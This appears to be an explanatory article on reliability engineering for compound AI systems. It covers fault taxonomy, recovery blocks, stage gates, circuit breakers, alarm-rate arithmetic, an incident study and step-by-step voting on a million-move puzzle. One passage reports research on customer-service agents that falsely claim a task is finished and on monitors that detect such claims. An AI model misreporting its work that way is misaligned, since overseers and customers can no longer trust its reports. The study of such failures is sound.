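# Reliability engineering for compound AI systems

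## Compound AI systems and the vocabulary of dependable computing

A compound AI system does its job through several interacting parts, at least one of them an AI model. The other parts can be search engines, databases, ordinary programs, further models, or people who approve and correct the output. Most of what the public calls "an AI" is compound. A chatbot that looks up a train time and works out the fare, for example, uses a language model, a search tool, a calculator and a program that passes text between them. Reliability engineering is the discipline of getting such a system to do what it should, over a stated period and under stated conditions, and of producing evidence that it does. Engineers developed most of its methods for systems such as flight controls and telephone exchanges, well before language models existed.

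The term "compound AI system" comes from an essay by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, which defines it as a system with "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". By this definition, a program that calls one model ten times is a compound system. The essay contrasts such systems with a bare model, which only makes a statistical prediction, such as the next word of a text. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued for building compound systems partly on grounds of reliability. In their example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but a system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) use the term more broadly and count planners, long-term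 memory and the software that coordinates the parts as components.

For reliability, what controls the order of steps in a compound AI system matters more than exactly which systems the term covers. A programmer can fix the order in ordinary code or let a model choose each next step. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps is an agent, and the ordinary software that builds its input, runs its tools and keeps its state is its harness.

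### One wrong document

A compound AI system might assist maintenance technicians in a factory. When a technician asks how to replace the seal on a pump, a retriever searches the company's manuals and returns the best-matching passages. A language model, the generator, turns those passages into a work instruction, and a tool orders the parts. A control program calls the retriever, the generator and the tool in that order and passes the output of each to the next.

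Suppose the manufacturer has revised the procedure but nobody has removed the old version from the collection. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe almost exactly this case, in which the retriever finds a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

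In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguished failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

In the factory, the old procedure in the collection is the fault. It can lie dormant for months if nobody asks about that seal. The technician's question activates it, and the retriever's list of results now contains a wrong passage, which is an error. The retriever fails when it passes this list to the generator, and for the generator that failure is an external fault. The fault puts an error into the generator's input, so the generator writes a wrong instruction and the tool orders the wrong seal.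 The error can still be stopped before the assistant as a whole fails, which happens only when something wrong crosses its outer boundary, that is, when the technician reads the instruction or the supplier receives the order.

Many errors never cause a failure. The generator might ignore the old passage because there is a newer one beside it, or the technician might notice the date. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on how much redundancy the system has, including unplanned redundancy, and on whether later steps use the erroneous part of the state.

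Deciding what to call the fault also takes judgment. The retriever returned close matches, as it was meant to. One engineer may blame the clerk who left the old manual in place, while another may blame the retriever's specification for omitting revision dates. Avižienis's group allowed for this by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error and by recognising specification faults, where a part complies with its written description but the result is still unacceptable. The choice of fault matters because each one implies a different repair.

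How a failure looks from outside matters as well. If the manual database is down, the control program gets an error message and can react. A fluent, confident and outdated instruction raises no alarm, and a common name for that is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues call it an unsignalled failure and keep "silent failure" for a part that sends nothing at all, so older texts can mislead on this point.)

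### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a job takes N steps, all of them necessary, and each comes out right with probability p. If errors strike the steps independently and nothing ever repairs them, the whole job comes out right with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N.$$

At p = 0.99, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. The probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. For p close to 1, that threshold is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Finishing 100 steps with 99% probability requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step, which is hard for a language model to achieve on open-ended work.

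Real systems depart from this baseline, because they repair some errors and because errors come in clusters.

Repair first. Put a check after every step that catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a right answer, and triggers one fresh attempt that is as good as the first. A step now ends right with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.9989, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 636. The model is no better than before. (Voting among several attempts at each step can produce the same kind of gain.)

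Dependence between failures can make a system more or less reliable. In a chain where every step must be right, clustered errors make the whole job more likely to succeed. If one job in a hundred goes wrong at every step, perhaps because of a wrong document at the outset, and the other 99 are flawless, then each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole job, however long it runs. Clustered errors make checks and spares less effective. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, and one in ten if they miss the same ones. When several parts fail together for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying the reliabilities of the components gave a misleading answer.

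So p^N is a poor forecast for any particular system, but it does show that the most effective way to improve reliability is to catch errors between steps, using checks that don't fail for the same reasons as the steps themselves.

### Saved states and acceptance tests

Engineers of fault-tolerant hardware could long rely on spare copies because chips wear out at different times, but copying a program doesn't protect against a mistake in it, since every copy contains the same mistake. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) addressed this harder problem of residual design errors. According to *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025), the 1975 paper introduced the recovery block, a way for a program to back out of an error and try something else.

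Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes how a recovery block runs:

1. On entry, the system marks a recovery point. From then on it saves the old value of any outside variable just before the program changes it.
2. The program runs the primary alternate, its preferred version of the code.
3. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program skips the remaining alternates and carries on.
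4. If the result fails the test, or the code crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system puts back every saved value and the program runs the next alternate, which does the job differently and preferably more simply.
5. If the last alternate fails as well, the whole block counts as failed. Where another recovery block encloses it, that block restores its own earlier state and tries its own next alternate.

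Melliar-Smith's example is a block that sorts a list of numbers, with a fast sorting routine as the primary alternate and slower ones as backups. The acceptance test checks whether the output is in order and whether its sum equals the sum of the input. This test is deliberately weaker than a check for full correctness, so a faulty routine that turned 1, 5, 6 into 2, 4, 6 would pass. Checking that the output contains exactly the original numbers would take more computation, and Melliar-Smith lets the designer decide how strict a test should be.

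The recovery block contains a checkpoint and a stage gate, which are easy to confuse. A checkpoint is a saved state from which execution can resume. A stage gate is a test that a stage's output must pass before the next stage may use it. Saving a checkpoint does not test the quality of the state, so if the control program in the factory saves its state after the old manual page has entered, restoring that state brings the old page back. A gate without a checkpoint can block the bad passage but leaves the system with no saved state to return to. Together they would let the control program save its state before retrieval, test whether every passage belongs to a current revision and, if any does not, restore that state and search a smaller index of approved manuals.

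Melliar-Smith reports that NASA staff suggested another use for recovery blocks. An old, heavily validated version of flight software can stay permanently as a spare behind a validated test, while improved versions run only as the primary. A team that swaps in a new language model every few months could do something similar, provided the older version is better tested.

How much does all this buy? Let f be the probability that a piece of code produces an error and g the probability that the acceptance test misses it. Melliar-Smith shows that, for small f, the probability of a wrong result slipping out of a single block is about

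$$E \approx g f.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the number of alternates, as long as there are at least two, because a third or fourth matters only in the rare cases where the test has rejected the earlier ones. With f at 1% and g at 10%, about one result in a thousand is wrong and undetected, and only a better test will improve on that. Nesting makes the test even more important. If each alternate contains M inner blocks, undetected errors from all of them reach the outer level, which reduces errors only when gM is below 1. With ten inner blocks, the outer test has to catch more than nine errors in ten to help.

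Melliar-Smith then relaxes the assumption of independence. Some errors are random coding slips, while others are systematic misunderstandings that affect every alternate and the test too. Recovery blocks reduce the random errors by the factor g but do not reduce the systematic ones. If a tenth of that 1% is systematic, the rate of undetected errors is about 0.19% rather than 0.1%, and even a test that caught every random slip would leave 0.1%. He expects this to matter most in mature flight software, because thorough validation has already removed most of the random slips.

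When several processes exchange messages, rolling one back can invalidate what the others have received. If the generator returns to a state before it sent an instruction, the ordering tool must return to a state before it received that instruction. That may undo a stock report the tool had sent to the retriever, and the rollbacks can continue until every part is back at the beginning. Randell called this the domino effect in his 1975 paper. In his remedy, the "conversation", the interacting processes set their recovery points together, and none can leave until all have passed their tests.

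### Evidence at each stage

A gate gives a verdict at the moment of use, but people who have to certify or repair a system also need to know afterwards why anyone should have believed it. Airborne software has the strictest tradition of documenting this. DO-178C, the standard that American and European aviation authorities accept for such software, calls for traceability, which means that developers link each system requirement through the software requirements to the code, and each requirement to its test cases and their results. An inspector can follow these links in either direction, from a requirement to the test that covers it or from a piece of critical code to the requirement it serves. If the code serves no requirement, the developer has to explain why it is there.

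A trained model breaks this chain near the bottom, since no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. A compound system can still provide evidence about its stages. Zaharia and colleagues advised developers in 2024 to track every step an application takes, including its intermediate outputs. An evidence record goes slightly further and lists, for each stage, what the system did, on which inputs, and what anyone checked. In the factory, such a record would include the revision number of the retrieved page. With that number, a gate could reject the page automatically, or an investigator could find the cause in minutes.

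Records are much weaker if a system creates them only when it detects a problem. Melliar-Smith noted that a log of rejected results helps expose acceptance tests that reject good results, but that tests that accept bad results are harder to find. To help expose silent failures, the record has to include the results that passed.

Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, so that after any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow someone must document the change and retest the affected parts. An airliner's software changes rarely and under formal control. The manual collection in the factory may change every week, and the company that supplies the model may update it on a schedule of its own. (Some industries collect their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe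 enough for a stated use.)

### Failing in a chosen way

Some failures will get past every gate, so designers also decide what a failing system should do. A safe state is a condition, chosen in advance, in which a failing system does acceptably little harm. For a nuclear reactor it is usually shutdown, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent because stopping its engines would cause an accident.

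Much of classical fault tolerance gets easier if parts fail conveniently. Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider built a design method on this idea in 1983. Their fail-stop processor halts before a wrong result becomes visible to other processors, which can detect that it has halted. The rest of the system therefore never has to check whether a message from that processor is true. Avižienis and colleagues treat the property as a matter of degree, defining a system as fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, halting failures only.

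A language model on its own is far from fail-stop. It has no general mechanism that halts it when its answer is wrong, and wrong answers often look like right ones. Melliar-Smith warned in 1983 that a subsystem with a design error could behave arbitrarily and might produce "plausible but subtly misleading results", a description that could also fit the modern problem. Engineers can wrap the model in checks and have the harness stop or call a person when a check fails. The combination is fail-stop to the extent that the checks catch errors, which is again the quantity g. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person.

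Whether stopping counts as a success depends on which property is measured. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A maintenance assistant that refuses every question is completely unreliable but safe, as long as technicians have another source. One that gives 9,999 good instructions and then one that causes a pressurised pipe to burst is very reliable but may be unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long insisted on this distinction between reliability and safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the two separately because stopping can preserve safety while blocking completion.

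### Four assumptions

Melliar-Smith explicitly stated what recovery blocks assume. The specification must be correct, the acceptance tests must detect errors, the restoring mechanism must work, and the alternates must be independent of one another and of the tests. Traceability and fail-stop design rely on some of the same assumptions. For compound AI systems, the four main assumptions are that something can detect failures, that parts fail independently, that the system can undo its effects, and that people can specify correct behaviour.

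Errors are hard to detect even in conventional software. Melliar-Smith reports that after many system failures, investigators found that earlier test cases had triggered the same fault but nobody had recognised the resulting error. Wang and colleagues describe a further difficulty with language models. An integrity check shows only that nothing has altered or damaged a stored item. Whether an agent should rely on the item depends on its source and meaning, so the old manual page would pass the check even though the agent should not rely on it.

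Melliar-Smith worried most about the assumption of independence. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults that recur whenever the same conditions return from elusive faults, which are hard to reproduce. Running the same design again can overcome an elusive fault, but a recurring one calls for a separate design. A language model that samples its answers at random plausibly has both kinds. A second attempt will fix some of its errors and repeat others, and it is hard to tell from a single wrong answer which kind of fault caused it.

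The assumption about undoing holds inside a recovery block because everything the block changes is in memory, where the system can restore it. The system cannot undo an order that has reached a supplier. Earlier researchers recognized this limit, and Melliar-Smith mentions a rival scheme that allowed recovery after a program had committed to its results, through compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. Another standard precaution is the idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes a new request on each retry. The second request may differ from the first, in which case a key derived from the first may not match and the supplier may ship two seals.

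That leaves specification, the only assumption that Melliar-Smith found common to testing, mathematical proof and fault tolerance. If the specification is wrong, programmers will implement the mistake and validators will enforce it. Wang and colleagues specify an agent's task by the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold along the way, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. These could be specified fairly well for the factory assistant, but it is much harder to specify any of them for a request such as "sort out the maintenance backlog". Melliar-Smith's definition of a system required a specified service. He meant it to exclude "intelligent" systems that could determine their own goals and algorithms, because nobody yet understood them well enough to consider their reliability. An agent that plans how to carry out its task at least partly fits the description of the systems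 he excluded.

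## Checks between components, tested on 150 incidents and injected faults

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to measure how many errors are caught by checks between steps. They sorted 150 incident reports into 23 kinds of failure, built a small compound AI system, injected one fault of each kind and recorded how much five protective patterns helped. They report large effects, from 64% to 92%, but they measured these only on the test system, not on the 150 incidents.

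### What went wrong in the incidents

Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as the toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 were anonymised reports from companies that ran such systems in 2024 and 2025. An incident qualified if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or set off a call to the engineer on duty. Two researchers coded each report independently, noting which boundary between components had failed, how the failure spread and how long it took someone to notice. They then merged their codes into five categories:

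- Retrieval failures made up 38 incidents (25.3%). The commonest kind was an index that no longer matched the documents or the model.
- Generation failures made up 31 (20.7%), including invented answers and broken output formats.
- Tool failures made up 29 (19.3%), often because one slow service held up everything else.
- Orchestration failures made up 28 (18.7%). In one of them, a control program retried a malformed response all weekend and ran up $2,400 in fees.
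- Integration failures made up 24 (16.0%), such as two components that disagreed about a data type or a text encoding.

These shares depend on the coders' judgment about where the cause lay, as with the superseded pump manual. Twelve incidents of "hallucination under noisy context" count as generation failures, although the noise often comes from the retriever. Counting all twelve as retrieval failures instead would raise retrieval's share to a third of the total.

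About half the incidents (51%) were silent failures that every health check missed. People took 4.2 days on average to detect one, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes they took to detect a crash. The real gap is probably wider, because failures that go unnoticed don't get post-mortems. The classification of incidents also looks loose. Paul and Nandy put 22% of incidents in a group whose outputs had a valid form but the wrong meaning. Health checks miss these too, so by their definitions all of them should also be silent failures, yet they report that only 11% of incidents fall into more than one such group.

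In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a lower share of silent failures. They injected faults such as lost, delayed and truncated messages across more than 29,000 runs of systems in which several language-model agents exchange messages. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing but the rest still parsed. Because the share varies so much with the mix of faults, 51% can't be assumed to hold for compound systems in general.

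### An index rebuild that no monitor noticed

Paul and Nandy open with a system that answered questions from a document collection. Its retriever represented each document as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and kept these in an index. For each question $q$, the retriever computed another embedding and returned the $k$ documents $d$ with the highest cosine similarity,

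$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

Rebuilding the index then changed how the stored embeddings were normalised, which usually means scaled to a standard length. This shifted the similarity scores, and about 40% of the documents the retriever returned were now irrelevant. The generator still wrote fluent answers from them. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

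The health checks showed no fault because they measured response time, error rate and uptime for each component separately. The retriever always returned the $k$ nearest documents, however far they were from the question, and the generator produced text from them, so neither component failed by these measures. Only comparing the question with the documents would have exposed the error, and none of the monitors did this.

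Rescaling alone cannot change a true cosine similarity, because the formula divides by the lengths of both vectors. The account would make sense if the index computed only the numerator, a common shortcut that gives the cosine when every vector has length one. In a second incident in the paper, a scheduled job re-indexed a company's documents with a newer embedding model while the retriever kept encoding questions with the old one. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so nothing crashed. Mean similarity dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, and a user complained after nine days.

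Readers can't check the anonymised incidents, but one of the same type is public. According to a post-mortem quoted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic changed its coding agent Claude Code on 26 March 2026 to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. Anthropic located the fault where the agent's context management, its API and the model's extended reasoning meet, and reported that the change had passed several code reviews and unit tests. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public and that the bug appeared only in stale sessions. The blog gu-log (2026) dates the fix to 10 April, 15 days after the change.

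### Five patterns

A circuit breaker sits between a component and whatever calls it, and counts the component's failures. In Paul and Nandy's version, five failures within 30 seconds open the breaker, and for the next 30 seconds callers immediately get a prepared fallback response instead of waiting for the component. Avoiding that wait matters because, in eight of the ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. A breaker gives the component something like the fail-stop property from outside, provided it can detect that the component is failing. A language model call usually returns a success code even when the output is nonsense, so Paul and Nandy want breakers to monitor quality scores as well as error codes.

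The paper calls stage gates "quality gates". The gate between the retriever and the generator requires the retrieved documents to have a mean cosine similarity to the question above 0.62, so it would have stopped the second company's documents, which averaged 0.41. A gate after the generator checks that the answer is factually consistent with the retrieved text. Neither gate would have helped the factory technician, because an outdated page about the right seal is as similar to the question as the current page, and an answer copied from the outdated page is consistent with it.

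Component isolation gives each component its own memory, network connections and share of any rate limit, so a tool that uses up its share slows only itself. A semantic validator checks whether a well-formed value makes sense, for example whether a number falls in the expected range or an answer addresses the user's question. A typed interface specifies the fields a message must contain and their types, and rejects any message that doesn't match.

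To test the patterns, Paul and Nandy built a system of six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker, a generator, a tool executor with four tools, and an orchestrator (the control program). They wrote 23 fault scenarios, one per failure mode, such as silently swapping the embedding model or adding 200 milliseconds of delay. They ran each scenario 100 times with each candidate pattern and 100 times without it.

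| Pattern | Effect, with 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | 89% ± 4% fewer components reached by a fault (3.8 down to 0.4) | under 2 ms; 30 seconds of fallback responses once open |
| Stage gate | 73% ± 6% of silent degradation caught | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Component isolation | 64% ± 5% fewer concurrent requests affected (78% down to 28%) | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validator | 81% ± 7% of semantic errors caught | 80–150 ms |
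| Typed interface | 92% ± 3% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per boundary |

Systems with three or more patterns recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. For applications that can't tolerate the 120-millisecond delay, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background, so that they log bad outputs without blocking them. The user then gets the bad answer before anyone reads the log.

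### How far the figures carry

All these effects come from one six-component system, and Paul and Nandy ask readers to treat them as indicative. I think a bigger limitation is that each injected fault mirrors a failure mode the researchers had already described and designed the patterns to handle.

A pattern's score on the faults it was built for is weak evidence of how well it will handle unforeseen ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a perfect score on test cases written against its own rules, and treats this as proof that the software works as specified, not that the rules catch attacks in the field.

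The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. Repeating one fault 100 times shows how consistently a gate handles that fault. Suppose a gate always caught 8 of 11 kinds of silent fault and always missed the other three. Its catch rate would be 73%, and more trials would narrow the interval around that figure. But as a sample of the faults that might occur, 8 out of 11 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

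Paul and Nandy acknowledge that unstructured monitoring is a naive baseline, because production teams commonly retry failed calls with growing pauses between attempts. They left a comparison with that practice for later work. The baseline recovery time of 28.7 minutes is also hard to reconcile with silent failures that take days to detect in the field. The paper and the slides are inconsistent about what a single pattern achieves. In the paper, no pattern alone addresses more than 40% of the failure modes, but in the slides, 40% is the largest cut in recovery time from any one pattern.

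The 92% figure for typed interfaces can't apply to the integration incidents as a whole, because about a fifth of them were cascades in which a component exhausted a rate limit, and checking data types doesn't prevent that.

One of the integration anecdotes also doesn't make sense as told. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 after being passed from Python to a TypeScript program and back, failed a strict equality check, and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in the same 64-bit format, in which neighbouring values near 0.85 are about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ apart. The two numerals differ by only $10^{-17}$ and round to the same stored number, so an equality check would treat them as equal. The story could be true if one program compared the numbers as text, or used 32-bit numbers, in which 0.85 becomes roughly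 0.85000002. Even then, an ordinary type check would accept both values, because both are valid numbers.

Precision faults do happen, though. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a method for warning that an agent's run is likely to fail, sets its alarm threshold the smallest possible step above a calibration score. An early version compared the scores as 32-bit numbers, which lost that step and inflated the false-alarm rate in several runs.

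More generally, typed interfaces don't catch a wrong value of the right type. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested the effect of such errors by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where every call executed cleanly, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

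### What an alarm is worth

The table's largest omission is the false alarm rate, which Paul and Nandy do not report. A gate that rejected every output would catch 100% of silent degradation, so a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad, and the gate catches 73% of those. Assume also that it wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. Of the 20 bad outputs, it stops about 15 and misses 5. Of the 980 good ones, it stops 49. More than three alarms in four are therefore false. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad outputs, $d$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

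$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With these numbers, the gate is worth using if letting an error through does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. A burst pipe clearly meets that threshold when a false alarm takes a few minutes of a technician's time, but a bad film recommendation may not. False alarms also add up along a chain. If they were independent, five such gates in a row would stop about 23% of good outputs at least once.

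The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic in at least one setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task when the database shows otherwise. A simple text classifier that flagged 10% of conversations caught 72% of these false claims, and half its alarms were correct, which works out to a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A language model acting as judge caught 13% at the same flag rate. The classifier's alarms were correct more often than those in the worked example because false claims were more common, at about 7% of conversations.

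Other monitors do worse. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), formal monitors that check recorded agent runs against rules catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of harmless runs. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the break-even point for monitors on simulated robots. One monitor detected 87.9% of failures, but many of its alarms came late. Acting on its alarms was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%, and the measured rate was 7.25%.

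Thresholds also go out of date when a component changes. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, the false-alarm rate tripled when the same threshold was applied to runs planned by a different model, a frontier one. A similarity cutoff of 0.62 could fail in the same way, because another embedding model may score good matches on a different scale. A team that upgrades its retriever therefore has to recalibrate the cutoff.

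### Gates and monitors in other experiments

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) report a check, or gate, that raised hardly any false alarms. They built a chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer) that turned company filings into financial reports, and altered 346 figures in the first agent's output. Without checks, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report, compared with 16.2% when there was a gate after each agent. The first gate alone caught 75.4%, because later agents had not yet worked the figures into growth rates and prose.

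The gates had a big advantage because they compared each figure with reference values that a working system would seldom have. Singh and Pawar count one false alarm in 266 interventions, but 266 is also the number of altered figures the gates caught, so the count may leave out alarms about figures that nobody had altered. Their comparison with a single check at the end, where 58.4% of errors survived, is less informative than it looks because that check could flag errors but not correct them, and therefore couldn't lower the survival rate. In 87 of the 266 cases, the gate removed the altered figure but the next agent failed to put in the correct one.

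It also helps to compare a monitor with chance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that caught 85.2% of failures, with 86.4% of its alarms correct. Most of those runs apparently failed anyway, so most random alarms would have been correct too. At a nearby setting the reported lift was 1.02, which in the usual sense of the term means that the monitor's alarms were correct only 2% more often than random ones would be. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers and found it no better than withholding answers at random. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks. An unmonitored run had answered 100 of them wrongly, compared with an expected 130 if the tasks had been chosen at random. Some of that shortfall reflects variation between runs.

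In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) wrote rules that monitor an agent's actions and intervene in situations that had preceded earlier failures. For example, an agent may start a server inside its own session and then try to finish, which would shut the server down. The rule prompts the agent to relaunch the server separately and test the connection. To test whether the content of the advice mattered, they added a stronger control than any of those above, a sham that interrupted the agent at the same moments with generic advice to review its work.

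On the 14 tasks the rules covered, agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules, 11 with no rules and 10 with sham rules. The real rules beat the sham by 25 percentage points (interval 7 to 46, p = 0.061), so the effect is promising but far from settled. The rules never intervened on 16 other tasks, where no intervention was needed. The tasks came from the same pool Agarwal and Jain had used to develop the rules, and both co-founded the company that makes the underlying software.

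Narrow rules were also much cheaper. On a full suite of 87 tasks, the narrow set, written for a mid-priced model, intervened on 15 tasks and raised total costs by 0.9%. A broader set, written for a more expensive model, intervened on 81 and raised costs by 47.7%.

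## Voting at every step in a million-step task

Unlike a gate or monitor, voting can catch an error even if nobody has worked out in advance what a bad output looks like. The harness asks a model the same question several times and accepts the winning answer, so it needs a way to compare answers but not a way to check which one is right.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small language model through 1,048,575 consecutive moves of a puzzle without a mistake. A single call to the model got about one move in 450 wrong, so by the p^N rule, a chain of that length without voting would have had roughly a 1 in 10^1,000 chance of being correct. The mathematics behind this gain assumes that repeated attempts at a step fail independently, which is very similar to an assumption that software engineers argued about for much of the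 1980s.

### One move per call

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) is an account by Cognizant, whose AI lab ran the million-step experiment with the University of Texas at Austin. It describes an earlier Apple study in which Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 had to produce whole solutions by themselves and failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

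MAKER, the system that Meyerson's group built, makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed rule. The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move left it alone, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Anyone who follows this rule will solve the puzzle for any even number of disks. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the harness copies both into the next call, which contains no other history.

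For each move, the harness collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, voting stops after three answers if they all match, but takes at least five if one of them differs. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Before the vote, the harness discards any response that runs past 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or breaks the required format, and asks again. The format check also confirms that the new position contains each of the 20 disks exactly once, but not that the move is legal. This makes it a weak acceptance test, much like Melliar-Smith's test that a sorted list still has the same sum.

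### Why k grows so slowly

Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and suppose that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for the voting rule. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Switching every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$, which is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times the original sequence's probability.

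Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the same factor relates the total chance of a wrong decision to the total chance of a right one. The two totals add up to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

This is the classical formula for the "gambler's ruin", in which two players bet until one of them is k coins up. If the task has s steps and they are independent, then

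$$P(\text{task right}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

At p = 0.99, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of finishing without error | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
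| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

One extra vote per step raises the chance of finishing from 34% to 99%, because it divides the error rate at each step by 99. For the same reason, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, when errors are rare, the chance of finishing is close to $e^{-s((1-p)/p)^k}$. To keep it at or above some target t, the required lead is about

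$$k \ge \frac{\ln s - \ln \ln (1/t)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Only the first term in the numerator depends on the length of the task, and it is a logarithm. The total number of calls therefore grows roughly as s ln s. The calls for one step can run in parallel, although the steps themselves have to wait for one another.

Requiring a lead is also more efficient than stopping when any answer has three votes in total. At p = 0.99, the simpler rule uses about as many calls but makes nearly ten times as many wrong decisions, because a wrong answer can win by three votes to two.

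The formula also shows why each call should make only one move. Suppose a call returned m moves, and two votes matched only if their whole sequences were identical. The call would be correct with probability p^m, which shrinks as m grows. With p = 0.99 and a target of 95%, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the task would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

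### An inaccurate model can be the cheapest

To choose a model, the researchers tried candidates on a random sample of moves. The rule in the prompt fixes the correct move at every position, so they could mark the answers automatically. They then calculated k and the expected cost of the whole puzzle for a 95% chance of success. Some of the projections that Meyerson and colleagues report are:

| Model | Errors per move | k | Projected cost |
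|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 1.0 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| qwen-3 | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| deepseek-v3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| kimi-k2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| haiku-4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

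Another small model, llama-3.2-3B, got every sampled move wrong, and no amount of voting can rescue that.

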